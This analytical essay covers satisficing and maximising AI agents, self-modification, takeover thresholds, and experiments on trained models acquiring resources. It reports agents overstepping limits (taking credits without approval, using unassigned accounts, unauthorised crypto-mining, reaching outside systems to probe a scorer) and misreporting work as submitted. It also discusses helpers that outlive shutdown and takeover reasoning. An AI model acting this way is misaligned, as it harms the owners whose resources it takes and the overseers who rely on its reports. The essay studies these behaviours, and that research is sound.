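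Another answer is that a large set of preferences may include one against taking things. In the earlier example of an agent with 20 preferences, the chance that at least one was insatiable came to about 88 per cent. If each preference also has a 10 per cent chance of being one that plundering the Earth would frustrate, the chance of having at least one of those is also about 88 per cent. Having more preferences therefore makes both kinds more likely, and the result depends on which are stronger. An objection worth 0.02 outweighs an insatiable preference that can add only 0.01, but not one that places a much higher value on acquiring a billion galaxies.

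Yudkowsky and Soares offer chimpanzees as a reason for pessimism. Many people care about chimpanzees and try to protect them, yet chimpanzees are endangered because people also want land and wood. The example is a good reason to doubt that a little goodwill is enough. It applies less well to a single AI, because the people who love chimpanzees are often not the people who clear the forest. A single agent that cared about chimpanzees would weigh that concern every time it considered cutting down a tree, though it might still cut it down.

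The objection is strongest when applied to its actual subject, a superintelligence, for which a takeover might be almost certain to work. A threshold of 99 per cent then offers no protection, and even a bounded preference worth 0.01 is enough reason to act. Mallen and Forethought largely agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about this case. Redwood Research warns that satisfying preferences that take few resources to satisfy will not restrain AIs vastly more powerful than humanity, and Forethought says much the same about its salaries. The two sides disagree mainly about whether there will be a period when AIs are capable enough to be useful but still unsure of winning, and how much people could achieve during it.

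Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a fully satisfiable AI could still be a disaster. It might need a whole solar system to be satisfied, and the easiest way to get one might begin with stripping the Earth. Or it might want very little but regard people as a threat, because they could build a rival superintelligence that wanted more. These are good reasons not to equate "satisfiable" with "safe", and they are why Mallen specifies preferences that take few resources to satisfy. An agent that needs ten paperclips by Friday has no use for a solar system, and a rival threatens its goal only if the rival could exist before Friday.

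## Whether a satisficing agent remains a satisficer

Deadlines, penalties and the risk of failure can each give a maximiser a reason to stop acquiring resources. A satisficer doesn't seem to need such a reason, because in the workshop it can accept policy A, with a 0.98 chance of ten clips, while knowing that B and C would do better. But if it can rewrite its own program, it could also rewrite the rule that makes A good enough. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that this would often be the easiest way for it to reach its threshold. Whether he is right depends partly on the definition of "good enough", and the people who discussed his post used at least two.

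### Two meanings of enough

Suppose nine paperclips are enough. One agent is content once the number of clips it expects, on average, reaches nine. Another counts clips only up to nine and maximises the average of that capped count. With E for the expected value, the two agents care about

min(E[clips], 9)  and  E[min(clips, 9)].

The first formula caps the average, and the second caps each outcome before averaging. A commenter on Armstrong's post illustrated the difference with a gamble that has a 10^-100 chance of producing 10^101 clips and otherwise produces none. The average is ten clips, so the first agent accepts, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. The second agent counts the jackpot as only nine clips, so it values the gamble at 9 × 10^-100 and would rather have a single clip for certain.

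| Option | Average number of clips | Average, counting at most nine | Agent content with an average of nine | Agent that maximises the capped count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine clips for certain | 9 | 9 | Accepts | Chooses |
| A 90% chance of ten clips | 9 | 8.1 | Accepts | Rejects |
| A 99.9% chance of ten clips | 9.99 | 8.991 | Accepts | Rejects |
| A 10^-100 chance of 10^101 clips | 10 | 9 × 10^-100 | Accepts | Rejects |

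The second row is Armstrong's example of contentment, an agent that stops once it is 90 per cent sure it has made ten clips. The capped agent would not stop there, because it is a maximiser with a limited goal. If nine certain clips were not available, it would go to great lengths to get from the second row to the third, as Bostrom's AI does when it recounts its million clips.

Each agent therefore has a fault that the other lacks, and combining a cap with a threshold avoids both. *Mild optimization*, an entry on AI systems that do a task without pushing it to extremes, considers an agent that scores success as 1 and failure as 0 and may carry out any policy with an expected score of at least 0.95. The satisficer in the workshop follows this rule. It can't accept the jackpot gamble, because no outcome scores above 1 and a policy therefore needs at least a 95 per cent chance of success. It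 may also stop without checking its work, but Armstrong's argument still applies to it.

### Why a satisficer might rewrite itself

Armstrong starts from a comparison. Other things being equal, the expected utility of a world that contains a maximiser of U is at least as high as that of a world that contains a satisficer of U instead:

E[U | a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U exists].

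The maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, whereas the satisficer sometimes does not. Suppose the satisficer has found a complicated strategy that meets its threshold. It could also meet the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the strategy to its new self. Armstrong argues that this is the easier way if the satisficer can rewrite itself simply. He concludes that unless designers ban every variant of this move, we should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

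Armstrong mentions an exception to the comparison for cases where others penalise an agent for being a maximiser. If the workshop's owner switches off any agent that has tampered with its decision rule, tampering is a poor way to get ten clips.

The argument shows that a satisficer may become a maximiser, but not that it will. *Agents that don't become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) explains why it may. Let g(p) be 1 if policy p's expected utility is at or above the threshold, and 0 otherwise. A satisficer wants g to be as high as possible. If policy p has a higher expected utility than policy q, then g(p) is at least as high as g(q), so a satisficer can always accept a maximiser's choice. The reverse isn't true, because a maximiser won't accept a policy merely for being above the threshold.

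Armstrong can show that the satisficer is likely to rewrite itself only by also assuming that it favours whatever is easiest. Even then, the new maximiser still has to bend the wire to make the clips, so rewriting adds a step. It saves effort only if the agent ignores all the work its successor does, and that saving may be small when the wire is already on the desk.

### Sally's game show

A commenter called BruceyB supplied a case in which a satisficer has to change in order to reach its target. Sally, who has a target of nine paperclips, is about to go on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 clips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she would take the nine clips, since they meet her target. Before the toss, her expected number of clips is therefore

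½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5.

A maximiser would turn down the nine clips and could expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

So Sally meets her target if she becomes a maximiser before the toss, but not if she stays as she is. Armstrong liked the example and added a mention of it to his post.

Sally has a reason to rewrite herself only if her target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. With a target of 8.5 or less, she could stay as she is. With a target of 9.5, she would refuse the nine clips without any rewriting, though her expected total before the toss would still fall short.

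Sally only has to commit to refusing the first prize, and doesn't have to become a maximiser in the rest of her life. A satisficer that chose a complete policy at the start and kept to it would refuse it anyway. Armstrong inferred that such an agent would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. But as another commenter pointed out, it can still use its original way of choosing whenever several policies meet the threshold. Several do in the workshop, but only one does in Sally's game, because her target is the most that anyone could expect to win.

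Armstrong adds that an agent of limited intelligence might become a maximiser as a precaution, in case it failed to work out all the right commitments in advance. This seems a more serious worry, since real tasks involve many more choices than a game show. The worry applies mainly to agents with demanding targets, because an agent that expects to exceed its threshold by a wide margin can make some bad decisions and still meet it.

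The example also depends on the definition of a satisficer. If Sally valued only the first nine clips, she would expect 8.5 whether or not she took the first prize, and would have no reason to change.

### Reasons to stay the same

The simplest reply to Armstrong is that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. The workshop agent needs only 0.95 and expects 0.98 from bending the wire on its desk. One answer in the discussion was that becoming a maximiser would also meet the threshold, while remaining a satisficer might not, because an agent satisfied with being a satisficer would never get anything done. That is true of an agent that sits idle, but the workshop agent can meet its threshold by bending the wire.

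An agent with no reason to change itself may also have no reason to stay the same. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would only build a successor, or rewrite itself into one, that thinks as it does in that respect. A paperclip maximiser is stable in its goal because it would only build other paperclip maximisers. A satisficer will approve of building another satisficer, so Yudkowsky calls it reflectively consistent, but it isn't stable because it may also approve of building a maximiser. Sally's case suggests that satisficers aren't always consistent either, since she can't reach her target by staying as she is.

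A designer might try to solve this by requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold forever. A reply to Armstrong's post points out that the agent could meet this requirement by reaching the threshold and then blinding itself or switching itself off, because its expected utility could not fall without new information.

Another reply puts the limit inside the utility function. The capped agent gains nothing from a tenth clip, and it has a reason not to become an uncapped maximiser, which might stake all nine clips on the jackpot. This reply works, but it is easy to put the cap in the wrong place. A commenter who thought Armstrong had been unfair to satisficers proposed a utility equal to the expected number of clips, up to a maximum of nine. This caps the expected number instead of the actual number, so it describes the first agent again. The commenter accepted that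 this agent would be indifferent between staying a satisficer and becoming a maximiser.

Armstrong thought the dispute had become one about words, because one kind of satisficer tends to become a maximiser and the other already is one. He was right, but the second kind maximises a capped goal, so it has much less use for extra resources such as metal.

### Too much as well as too little

The same commenter also suggested an agent that is satisfied only if the expected number of clips is between 8 and 11. A maximiser would probably make far more than 11 clips, so this agent has a reason not to become one. Armstrong later studied such agents, which he called doubly bounded satisficers.

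In his 2017 example, three actions produce utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants its expected utility to be between 4 and 6. One action, picked uniformly at random, becomes unavailable, and the agent chooses between the other two. It can decide in advance which action it would take from each pair.

| Policy | If 0 and 5 remain | If 5 and 10 remain | If 0 and 10 remain | Expected utility |
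|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the larger | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 |
| Take the smaller | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| One circular policy | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| The other circular policy | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Take 5 if possible, otherwise toss a coin | 5 | 5 | 0 or 10 | 5 |

The maximiser's policy, in the first row, is too good to be acceptable. If the agent fixes one choice for each pair of actions, it has eight possible policies, and only the two circular ones are acceptable. The first of these takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, like Omohundro's driver who keeps circling between three cities. No maximiser with a consistent ranking of the three actions would choose this way.

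The agent can avoid going in circles by waiting to see which pair remains and following the last row. But Armstrong notes that this works only because of the numbers he chose. If the actions were worth 0, 4 and 11 instead, an agent left with 0 and 4 could not get its expected utility above 4, so it would want to commit beforehand to a circular policy, which would still average 5. The upper limit therefore keeps the agent from becoming a maximiser but does not ensure that it stays as it is. A commenter on the post calls the design highly unstable and expects it to turn quickly into something else.

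The agent may also prefer not to learn whether it has succeeded. Suppose the workshop agent needs its chance of success to stay between 0.95 and 0.99, and it currently puts that chance at 0.98. Counting the clips would move its estimate to nearly 1 or nearly 0, both outside the range, so it might refuse to count them. An employer would not want this behavior, which is the opposite of over-verification.

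Armstrong himself identifies a more serious flaw, which is that the agent can combine an extreme policy with deliberate inefficiency. If the takeover is certain to succeed, the workshop agent could seize the building 97 per cent of the time and otherwise do nothing, giving it about a 97 per cent chance of success. It could also seize the building every time and then sometimes throw a clip away. An aspiration-based agent can similarly hit its average by occasionally taking an extreme action. One commenter suggested setting a range for the variance as well as the average. That could help if the agent counts clips, but not if it only scores success or failure. In that case the average is the chance of success, p, and the variance is p(1 − p), so any policy with an acceptable average also has an acceptable variance.

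### Which acceptable policy?

Even a satisficer that never modifies its own program may take over the workshop, because policy C can meet its threshold, just as policy A does. *Mild optimization* identifies the same problem with its own threshold rule, which allows a modest solution but doesn't rule out an extreme one.

In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one commenter objected that a satisficer isn't well defined until we know how it chooses between two ways of satisfying its goal. Somebody replied that maximisers have the same problem. They do, but much less often, because two policies rarely have exactly the same expected utility. A satisficer with an easy task may need a way of breaking ties for nearly every decision.

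A satisficer's threshold doesn't stop it from doing more than necessary, though the usual picture of a satisficer assumes that it won't. In a comment on Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), a reader supposes that, for the agent, making ten paperclips is hardly any different from making ten paperclips and killing everyone. The agent may then do whichever its search finds first. Choosing at random isn't safe either if most acceptable policies involve acquiring resources, which is the basis of Turner's result on satisficers.

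Extreme policies can also arise from an agent's smaller decisions. *Mild optimization* points out that a program often has to pick one option from a list of good ones, and that taking the best is just as easy as taking one at random. An agent that satisfices over its main goal might use a maximising routine to find the cheapest supplier or plan its route to the shop. Each routine would be acceptable as long as the final policy met the threshold. The entry describes quantilizers as some progress, because a quantilizer isn't as willing as a satisficer to become a maximiser or build one.

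### Helpers that carry on

A designer could forbid the agent to change its own code, but the agent might then write a maximiser as a separate program. Tim Tyler raised this problem two years before Armstrong's post. In *Stopping Superintelligence*, he imagines somebody telling a machine to switch itself off and then facing "an army of its minions and hired help" still keen to finish the job. The machine has reasons to build such an army, since helpers give it more power and protect it from an attack on its central computer.

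Suppose it would take the workshop agent an hour to bend ten clips, but only a minute to copy a ready-made paperclip maximiser onto the office computer. If the copy is at least as likely to succeed, launching it also meets the threshold. An agent that breaks ties by choosing the policy that takes it the least effort would launch the copy. The agent would stop once there were ten clips, but the copy would keep making more. *Mild optimization* observes that a sufficiently clever but lazy person might also eventually build an AI to do the work, because that too takes only a limited effort.

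The helper could be dangerous without being a maximiser. One commenter gives the example of a simple machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself but never plans. If its builder forgot to give it a stopping condition, it could use up a great deal of metal.

Tyler thinks these problems are fairly tractable. The agent should count any machines it builds as part of its own body and switch them off when it switches itself off. It should keep track of outside contractors and tell them to stop. Before shutting down, it should spend some time in a quiet state in which its utility depends on not doing its earlier work, so that it has a reason to call off its helpers while it still can.

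Tyler also describes a dilemma about how far ahead the agent should look. If it cares about what happens after it is switched off, it has a reason to leave helpers behind to manage things. If it doesn't, it can put off problems until then. His example is an agent that values nothing after the year 2100, so it doesn't care what its waste does later. The dilemma is less severe if the designer sets separate time limits for the goal and for its side effects. An agent could value having ten clips only until Friday, but penalize a policy for everything that it or its helpers ever acquire. It would then have no reason to leave guards for the clips, and a good reason to switch off any it had built.

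### A tie-break for frugality

The capped agent has little use for a tie-breaking rule, because it prefers even slightly more certainty to slightly less. It needs a penalty on what it uses. The agent with an upper limit needs some way to rule out takeovers followed by deliberate waste. For the agent with only a threshold, the missing tie-break is the main problem, and a commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* proposed one. The agent considers possible solutions in order of their effort and harmful side effects, and takes the first that is good enough. If n(x) measures the effort and side effects of solution x, u(x) is its expected utility and u₀ is the threshold, the agent's task is to

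minimise n(x), subject to u(x) ≥ u₀.

To get the right amount of light in a room, this agent would consider adjusting the curtains very early. Launching a satellite to block the sun would come much later, and destroying the sun would come so late that the agent would almost certainly never reach it. In the workshop, if n measures what the agent acquires, policy A comes first and the agent stays at its desk.

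Most of the difficulty is now in defining n, which must include rented wire and whatever successors, helpers and contractors acquire for as long as they exist. Without their acquisitions, launching a maximiser appears to take only a minute's work. If n includes them, and the agent can foresee that the maximiser would take the building, then building a maximiser and becoming one both rank near the bottom of the list. That would answer Armstrong's original argument, but only as well as the agent can predict what a successor will do.

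The rule also needs a maximum value of n, beyond which the agent reports that it can't do the job. Without one, if somebody raised the workshop threshold to 0.999, only C would pass, and the agent would seize the building as the most frugal option left. Armstrong's informal description of a satisficer is an agent that is content to fail if it can't succeed without making a mess.

With such a maximum, the agent may not need to minimise n. *Mild optimization* warns that an agent trying to reduce its impact as far as possible would probably find any flaw in how its designers measured impact. It would be safer to let the agent take any policy that is good enough and acquires little enough. The choice among those policies would still be undefined, but a poor choice would matter much less.

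Armstrong tried to avoid listing everything that n should include. *Defining a limited satisficer* requires, among other criteria, that the agent not effectively help a maximiser of its own utility function or effectively resist an agent trying to minimise that function. *Creating a satisficer* (Armstrong 2015) turns these criteria into a design. One agent, which wants more of u and less of some other quantity v, designs the satisficer. A second agent, which wants more of v and cares very slightly about u, can veto the design. The first won't propose a satisficer that increases v much, and the second won't approve one that reduces v much. Neither the designer nor the satisficer's makers need to specify v in advance. Since v could be almost anything and resources are finite, Armstrong hoped that only a satisficer with a small effect on the world would pass.

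Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers, objected that a satisficer might destroy what people value without changing the expected amount of any v the agents had considered. Armstrong replied that harming people on a large scale would change the expected amount of v, because fewer people would be able to oppose a later agent that pursued it. Taylor then described how the satisficer could avoid such a change by holding a lottery and letting the winner take over the world. For almost every v, the lottery would include an agent that wanted more of it and another that wanted less, with their chances balanced so that the expected amount of v hardly changed.

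A limit on average acquisition has the same weakness. If seizing the building counts as 1,000 units and the agent may acquire 5 units on average, a policy with a 0.4 per cent chance of seizing the building is within the limit. A frugal tie-break therefore has to limit both the average amount acquired and the chance of a large acquisition. Otherwise the agent can gamble on seizing the building, much as the first satisficer gambled on 10^101 clips.

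## What trained AI systems do with limited tasks

The agents discussed so far have goals and decision rules that somebody stipulated. Developers can't write either directly into a language model. They adjust the billions of numbers inside it until its behaviour scores well, and any goal or rule it ends up with is a by-product. Whether a real system would complete a limited task with the materials it already has therefore depends on what goal and decision rule, if any, training produces.

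### Training on tasks that end

Developers often turn a language model into an agent through reinforcement learning. For example, the model tries to repair a program, an automatic test checks the repair, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely in future. Each attempt is an episode, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines in *Two sources of beyond-episode goals* as the period over which an action's consequences can affect how training changes the model.

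There is a good case that training on limited tasks, such as repairing code until it passes its tests, produces agents that stop when the task is done. Further work after the tests pass adds nothing to the score, and lowers it if the developers penalize computation. An agent that kept gathering resources would need a goal that persisted through training and scored at least as well as a simple habit of submitting the repair once the tests pass.

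Training also can't reward gains too small to show up during training. A guaranteed takeover of the workshop prevents 49 failures in 10,000 attempts, which might be enough to affect a long training run. A seventh recount of a million paperclips prevents about one failure in a billion, and nobody trains an agent for a billion episodes. So an agent is unlikely to learn to over-verify from its rewards alone. It would have to acquire a goal first and then work out that another recount would serve that goal.

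An agent that stops when its task is done can still learn to acquire resources along the way. Suppose developers train the paperclip agent and deduct 0.001 for every step it takes. A trip to the shop takes 20 extra steps and raises the chance of success from 0.98 to 0.995, so the agent gains 0.015 but loses 0.02, and training favours staying at the desk. If the developers halve the deduction, the trip loses only 0.01 and training favours making it. The agent doesn't learn to carry on after the tenth clip in either case, but with the smaller deduction it learns to acquire things before it gets there.

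### How a goal could outgrow its task

Developers might train an agent on an open-ended objective. Many real objectives have no stopping point, since a system can always be a little more helpful or keep its users engaged a little longer. An agent that came to value reward itself could also have an open-ended goal if the reward had no upper limit, although some preferences of that kind may take few resources to satisfy. Language models also learn from human writing, which includes many characters who want ever more money or power. A model playing such a character has an open-ended goal for as long as it plays the part, and if it can move real money, the owner could lose some of it.

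Carlsmith considers the possibility that training on time-limited tasks could give a model a goal that extends beyond them. A model trained to collect gold coins might develop the goal of getting coins in the current episode, or of getting coins over all time. If the model has no information that other episodes exist, both goals lead to the same behaviour and the same reward.

One reason to expect the longer goal is that goals don't come with time limits. A model that learns the goal of getting its maths problem solved may still have that goal when its five minutes are up. The main reason to doubt it is that training never directly encourages the longer goal and penalises it whenever it interferes with the task. Carlsmith imagines the model spending its five minutes on an impassioned letter asking the world to solve the problem within the next century. The model would score nothing, even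 though the letter might be more likely to get the problem solved than five minutes of work on it.

Both points seem right, but for different cases. Training works against the longer goal when pursuing it wastes effort in the episode. It has no effect when both goals always lead to the same actions. Developers can therefore create cases where the goals lead to different actions, such as an offer of more coins later for fewer coins now, and train the model not to accept. Carlsmith thinks this will often work as long as the model doesn't understand that it is in training. Once it understands this, it may turn down the offer to keep training from changing its real goal.

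Carlsmith adds that a model may not measure time as people do. If it learns to finish within 100 clicks, its training doesn't determine how many days that is, and he thinks this makes goals that outlast the episode more likely. A model might also begin with a mix of habits and half-formed desires and later decide, on reflection, that it really wants as many coins as possible, forever. Carlsmith is wary of this story because many reflective people still choose short-term goals.

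Training could even extend a goal's time horizon because the longer-term version scores better. Suppose a model has a short-term curiosity that distracts it from its work. Training might remove the curiosity, or it might turn it into a desire to be curious far in the future, so that the model works diligently now in order to survive until then. But training proceeds by tiny changes, each of which has to improve the score. Carlsmith doubts that a tiny change to the brain of a man who mostly wants to see his family this week could make him care mainly about the distant future. He doesn't rule it out, because people have been wrong before about what small steps can achieve, as they were about the evolution of eyes.

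A goal that outlasts the episode can still be limited, such as wanting one maths problem solved rather than wanting coins for ever. Carlsmith leaves open whether seeking power would be worthwhile for an agent with such a limited goal. However, a deadline in the agent's instructions would no longer limit its reasons to seek power.

### A shortcut and an official route

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on whether current models acquire things to complete a task. The researchers gave ten models seven office-like jobs to do at a computer terminal. Each job had an official route and a shortcut that the instructions never suggested. In one, a cloud service was about to slow down because its budget had run short, and the agent could either ask for an extension or, without the finance department's approval, move credits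 from another team. In another, the agent could submit a training job under a higher-quota account that nobody had assigned to it.

Every job came in eight versions, and each model tried each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 per cent). In the table, the counts for the basic and blocked versions come directly from Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, and the rest were calculated from the total and the differences they report.

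| Version of the job | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Basic: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Basic, with monitoring | 6 |
| Basic, but with vague rules | 14 |
| Basic, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with an existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

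The best evidence that models took the shortcut as a means to an end is that its use fell from 17 to 1 when it stopped being useful, even though the permission stayed the same. If they had taken it by mistake, or because they generally liked using other people's credits, we would expect a smaller drop. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate from about 2 to 18 per cent. Telling the models that success was critical had no effect, but the official route was open in that test and they nearly always succeeded, so they had little to gain by breaking a rule. A fairer test of high stakes would also block the official route.

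Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then reviewed the 86 cases with the help of a model. In 83 of them, the record supported the reading that the agent took a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document that set out the limits. Ignorance of the rules is therefore not a good general explanation, and neither is following the prompt, since no prompt asked for the shortcut.

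Reward hacking, getting the score without doing what the score is meant to measure, is harder to rule out. In two blocked runs, MiniMax M2.7 and Gemini 3 Flash presented an analysis as submitted and validly signed when the official submission had not gone through. An agent that wanted the work delivered would gain nothing from these false claims, though they could also be mistakes. To distinguish wanting the work done from wanting the score, one could give the agent a job where it can either fix a fault or pass the check for it, but not both.

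The experiment counts against the idea that these models maximise task completion. An agent that did so would take the shortcut whenever the official route was blocked and the shortcut worked. When the budget job was blocked, GPT-5.5 reported the remaining shortfall and left the job unfinished. But in some of the 173 blocked runs where the agent took no shortcut, it may have been unable to find a way round the block rather than unwilling to use one. None of the experiment's eight versions blocked the official route while permitting the shortcut, which would distinguish between these explanations.

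Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. Each model faced a blocked route 21 times, so a model with a true rate of 13 per cent would still have no cases in about one in 20 such experiments. The shortcuts were also concentrated in three jobs, which included the budget job but not the borrowed account, although both involve taking somebody else's computing resources.

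The amount the agents took also matters. In one blocked run, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short after safely cutting back its services, and it transferred 500 credits. This fits an agent with a limited goal and little regard for financial controls. It doesn't suggest that the agent was seeking resources beyond its task, though the job was short and there was nothing further to buy.

A small follow-up tested the Gemini models on the three jobs with the highest rates. With the official route blocked, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes cut this to 4 of 18: reminding the agent of the policy, stating the limit in the prompt, or giving it an approved way to report that it was stuck. A satisficer that tries to use few resources needs this last option when no low-resource action is good enough.

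Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 clear cases in which an agent mentioned that it might be in a test, ten of them in runs without a shortcut, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. They caution that the agents' jobs were short, simulated and without lasting consequences, and that such behaviour does not by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis.

### Running past a target

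A limited goal can also be to maintain a level, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees, where too much is as bad as too little. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can pursue such goals over 100 steps. It used two small models that are now old, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten trials each.

In the simplest version, the model had to keep one quantity near its target while the quantity randomly rose or fell by a few units at every step. The model could add to the quantity or wait. Both models largely succeeded. With two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, they often did well for dozens of steps and then began adding to one of them without limit. The next table shows the worst trial that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print, by GPT-4o mini. The last column shows their penalty of ten points for each unit of excess.

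| Step | Units added | Units above target | Penalty at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 24 | 240 |
| 31 | 15 | 309 | 3,090 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 | 10,380 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 | 109,840 |

The model received one point for each unit it added. At step 99 it earned 325 points this way but lost nearly 110,000, and it saw both figures. It could not gain by cheating, which rules out reward hacking in the usual sense, and the extra units served no stated goal.

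The model was more likely imitating its own past actions. From step 31 the amounts ran 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, and by the end 310, 315, 320, 325, which looks very much like continuing a number sequence. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list this among their hypotheses, along with a default towards maximising, trouble tracking several objectives at once, and internal drift over long repetitive tasks. They claim only to have described the behaviour, not to have explained its mechanism.

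A simple test would be to show the model the same situation without the history of its earlier moves, which it doesn't need in order to act sensibly. If it stops adding units, the history was responsible. If it continues, one could reverse the task so the quantity drifts upwards and the model has to remove units. A model maximising the quantity would leave the excess alone, while a model continuing a pattern might remove far too much. A follow-up post, *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, proposes further experiments on when and why models fail in this way.

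BioBlue also includes a test relevant to proposals to give AIs diminishing returns. At each step, the model divided ten units between two running totals. Each added unit earned less as its total grew, and the model lost points for imbalance. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first total from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 against 154. By then, adding ten units to the smaller total would have earned about 6.3 points, compared with 0.9 for the larger one, not counting an imbalance penalty of 460. Evidently, showing a model a reward with diminishing returns did not make it act as though its own returns diminished. A hint about balance in the instructions reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

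Pihlakas and Kuriakose annotated the failures by hand and give no overall rates, so the worst trials don't show how often runaway behavior occurs. The models also didn't always take too much. When they had to harvest a resource that regrew, Claude 3.5 Haiku took enough to hurt later harvests, but GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum and then took too little.

Groups of models have had similar trouble with shared resources. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), no model sustained a fishery, a pasture and a polluted environment through all five runs of each. Models did best with the fishery, perhaps because they had to follow only one variable, which again points to error more than greed. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) provides a better comparison. For agents that share one energy reserve, it calculates how much they would take if each maximised its own benefit and how much a planner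 would take on behalf of them all. Agents that took the selfish amount could be acquiring resources for the sake of their goals, but taking more than that would be a mistake even for a selfish agent.

### When the means outlast the end

An agent might acquire resources for a good reason and then fail to stop when that reason no longer applies. Arike and colleagues tested this in their *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift, using simulated stock trading in which making a profit conflicted with reducing emissions. Each agent pursued profit as an instrumental goal for a while, then had ten steps to return to its original goal. All the agents drifted further from that goal the longer they had pursued profit, though some drifted much more than others. They bought the wrong shares and failed to sell the ones they had bought for profit.

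Failing to sell old shares is weaker evidence that an agent values them than buying more is, because the agent may just have lost track of the task. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the simulation with newer models and ten random starts. At the end of a 32-step version, most of the newer models correctly identified their true goal but varied in how well they kept to it. Forgetting therefore doesn't fully explain the drift in models that identified the goal and still drifted.

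The same work tested for imitation by having another model take over from GPT-4o mini after 30 steps and inherit the record of its trades. Standard models tended to adopt some of the drift, whereas models that reason at length before acting generally recognised the right goal. The new model hadn't made the earlier profits, so its drift must come largely from the record of trades. A further test would give the new model only the current holdings and the original instructions. If it then sold the shares, that would show that the record had caused the drift.

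### Resources the task did not need

A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the servers training ROME, a software agent built by a team that used Alibaba's cloud. The developers first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that they then matched the alert times to episodes in which the agent was running code, and found that it had started the activity itself. The agent had made unauthorised network connections and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

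The agent's behaviour looks like the textbook case of a system that starts acquiring money during training, although *Let It Flow* reports that no prompt asked for it and the tasks didn't require it. The paper calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects", an awkward phrase because a side effect is not a means. If the agent mined coins in order to repair programs, one would expect it to spend them on something, but the paper mentions no such spending.

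The known facts fit several other explanations. The agent may have imitated the many people who mine cryptocurrency on servers they don't own. It may have tried actions largely at random, as reinforcement learning encourages, or followed instructions hidden in somebody else's code. The developers don't report how many episodes involved mining or whether they scored better than the rest, though either fact would help. If mining raised scores, training could have reinforced it. The most direct test would be to repeat the tasks from the same stage of training, once with a shop where coins buy extra computing time and once with nothing to buy. The amount of mining should depend on the shop only if the agent mines to help with its task.

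METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, now records incidents of this kind using two measures. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) defines "overreach" as how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, including by acquiring or using resources it wasn't meant to, and "deceptiveness" as what it did to avoid detection. These measures are useful for judging how serious an incident was, but they don't cover whether the resources were for the task.

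noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a bounded security evaluation reached outside systems, and that METR judged their main aim was to understand the evaluation's scorer. If that judgement is right, it supports the claim that a finite task can lead an agent to acquire resources, because access to a system is a resource and these agents gained access they hadn't been given or told to get. An agent unsure how its work would be scored could benefit from finding out, much as the paperclip agent benefits from a camera.

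It is also a case of reward hacking. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents working for days to get the scorer to accept cheats. The two explanations are compatible, since an agent whose goal is a high score has as much use for resources as one whose goal is the task. But the limit on the task may then have mattered less than the limit on the score, and it remains an open question whether the agents would have stopped once they had the score.

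The incident is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, but they were exchanging messages, so these were not 700 independent decisions, and many agents may have been copying others. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* also describes an agent that considered the activity malicious and refused to join, so the same kind of task didn't lead every agent to the same choice.

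Limited abilities may also explain some of the restraint in earlier systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which groups of agents run without human knowledge or permission, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR expected this to change within months. The companies could withdraw without notice and remove information about themselves, so the assessment is informative but not a full audit.

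The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for investigations into the motives behind the most serious incidents and how training produced them. Reading the agents' transcripts will not be enough, since noze reports that 7 per cent of those METR examined in the July case were spoofed. Investigators could also repeat the evaluation in a sealed copy and give the agents a full description of the scorer at the start. Agents whose only goal was to understand the scorer would then have no reason to leave. If they left anyway, investigators could make a high score impossible to fake and see whether they still left.
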